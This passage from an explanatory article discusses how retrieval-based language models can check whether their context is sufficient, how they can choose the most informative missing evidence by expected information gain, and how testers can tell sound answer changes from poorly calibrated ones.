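Sufficiency methods come closer to detecting missing evidence. They check whether the documents contain what the question requires, ideally before the model answers. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no context to 66.1% with insufficient context. A page on the right subject can apparently lead a model to answer when it should abstain.

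One approach is to train a model to judge whether the context is sufficient to answer the question. The judge in *S2G-RAG* (2026), tested on questions that need facts from more than one document, wrongly accepted 6.4% of insufficient contexts and wrongly rejected 31.6% of sufficient ones. At those rates, its approval multiplies the odds that a context is sufficient by about eleven. It triggers unnecessary searches more often than it misses gaps in the evidence.

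*Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) proposes a stricter method, in which the system lists the facts an answer requires, links each one to a page that contains it, and applies if-then rules until nothing new follows. If the answer is among the results, the system issues a certificate with the smallest set of facts that yields it. Otherwise, it reports which requirement is still unmet and searches for that next. The guarantee holds only if the list of requirements and the links are correct.

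The traveller's timetable would pass if the list required only a page giving the last departure. If the list also required confirmation that the railway had issued no later notice, the timetable could not provide it, and the system would search further. This works only if someone thinks of that requirement beforehand.

### Choosing the most informative missing evidence

Once a system knows that something is missing, it has to decide what to look for. The standard measure of a good choice is expected information gain, the average amount by which a result should reduce uncertainty:

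gain from x = H(p) − average of H(p after seeing x)

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the current probability that the hypothesis is true. At 50%, the uncertainty H is at its maximum of one bit, and a reader's expected gain from one more drug study chosen at random is 0.12 bits. If the manufacturer picks the study and can always find a positive one, the expected gain is almost zero, because the reader will receive a positive study whether or not the drug works.

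In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (October 2026), Igoe, Grand and colleagues tested whether models make such choices well. They built the test from published data on drugs, genes and human traits. A model read a hypothesis (for example, that a drug reduces a gene's activity in a certain type of cancer cell) and a list of sixteen related experiments with the results hidden, then chose which result to see first.

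| How the system chose | Information from the first result (bits) |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.023 |
| By prompting a model, best case | 0.062 |
| By calculating the expected gain, with real past results as examples | 0.131 |
| By calculating the expected gain, with simulated results | 0.155 |

The prompted models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The calculation used Ibis0, an open model that the researchers had trained to give accurate probabilities. For each experiment, another model wrote one hypothetical result that supported the claim under test and one that didn't, and Ibis0 estimated how each would change the probability it gave the claim. When the researchers just asked Ibis0 to choose among the experiments, it did no better than the other prompted models, so its accurate probabilities helped only when the system did the calculation explicitly.

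The 2.5-fold advantage is probably an overestimate. A version of Ibis0 also measured the information gained, which may favour experiments that Ibis0 predicted would be informative. When the researchers instead measured belief in the correct conclusion, the calculated choices only slightly outperformed prompted Opus 5. On the drug experiments, the best prompted model gained as much information as the calculated choices. The models also chose from a complete list of available experiments, which a model with a selected context lacks unless something like a trial register provides one.

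### Which changes count against an answer

A model that changes its answer when given a new selection may be reasoning well, because an answer ought to change when the evidence changes. Before running any of these tests, a tester therefore has to decide whether a sound answer would change.

| What the tester changes | What a sound answer does | What counts against the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The order of the same documents | Stays the same | Any change |
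| Adds a second copy of a study | Stays the same | Greater confidence |
| Draws a different six studies at random | Moves with the evidence and stays tentative | Unqualified verdicts that contradict each other |
| Adds the railway's notice | Changes to 22:55 | Staying at 23:40 |

A model can update in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Igoe and colleagues tested for this by showing models one result at a time and recording how far each one shifted the log-odds they gave the hypothesis. They then compared the shifts with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. Every model they tested overreacted on average, including both frontier models, and an untrained open model made changes about eight times larger than the outcomes justified. An overreacting model's conclusions will vary more between selections than the evidence warrants, so some of the disagreement in a redrawing test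 comes from the model.

In the drug example, the reasoner's probabilities of 36% and 77% are both right given the studies it drew. The reasoner contradicts itself only when it drops that condition, as in Suppes's example of Jones, and shortens the probabilities to "it does not work" and "it works".
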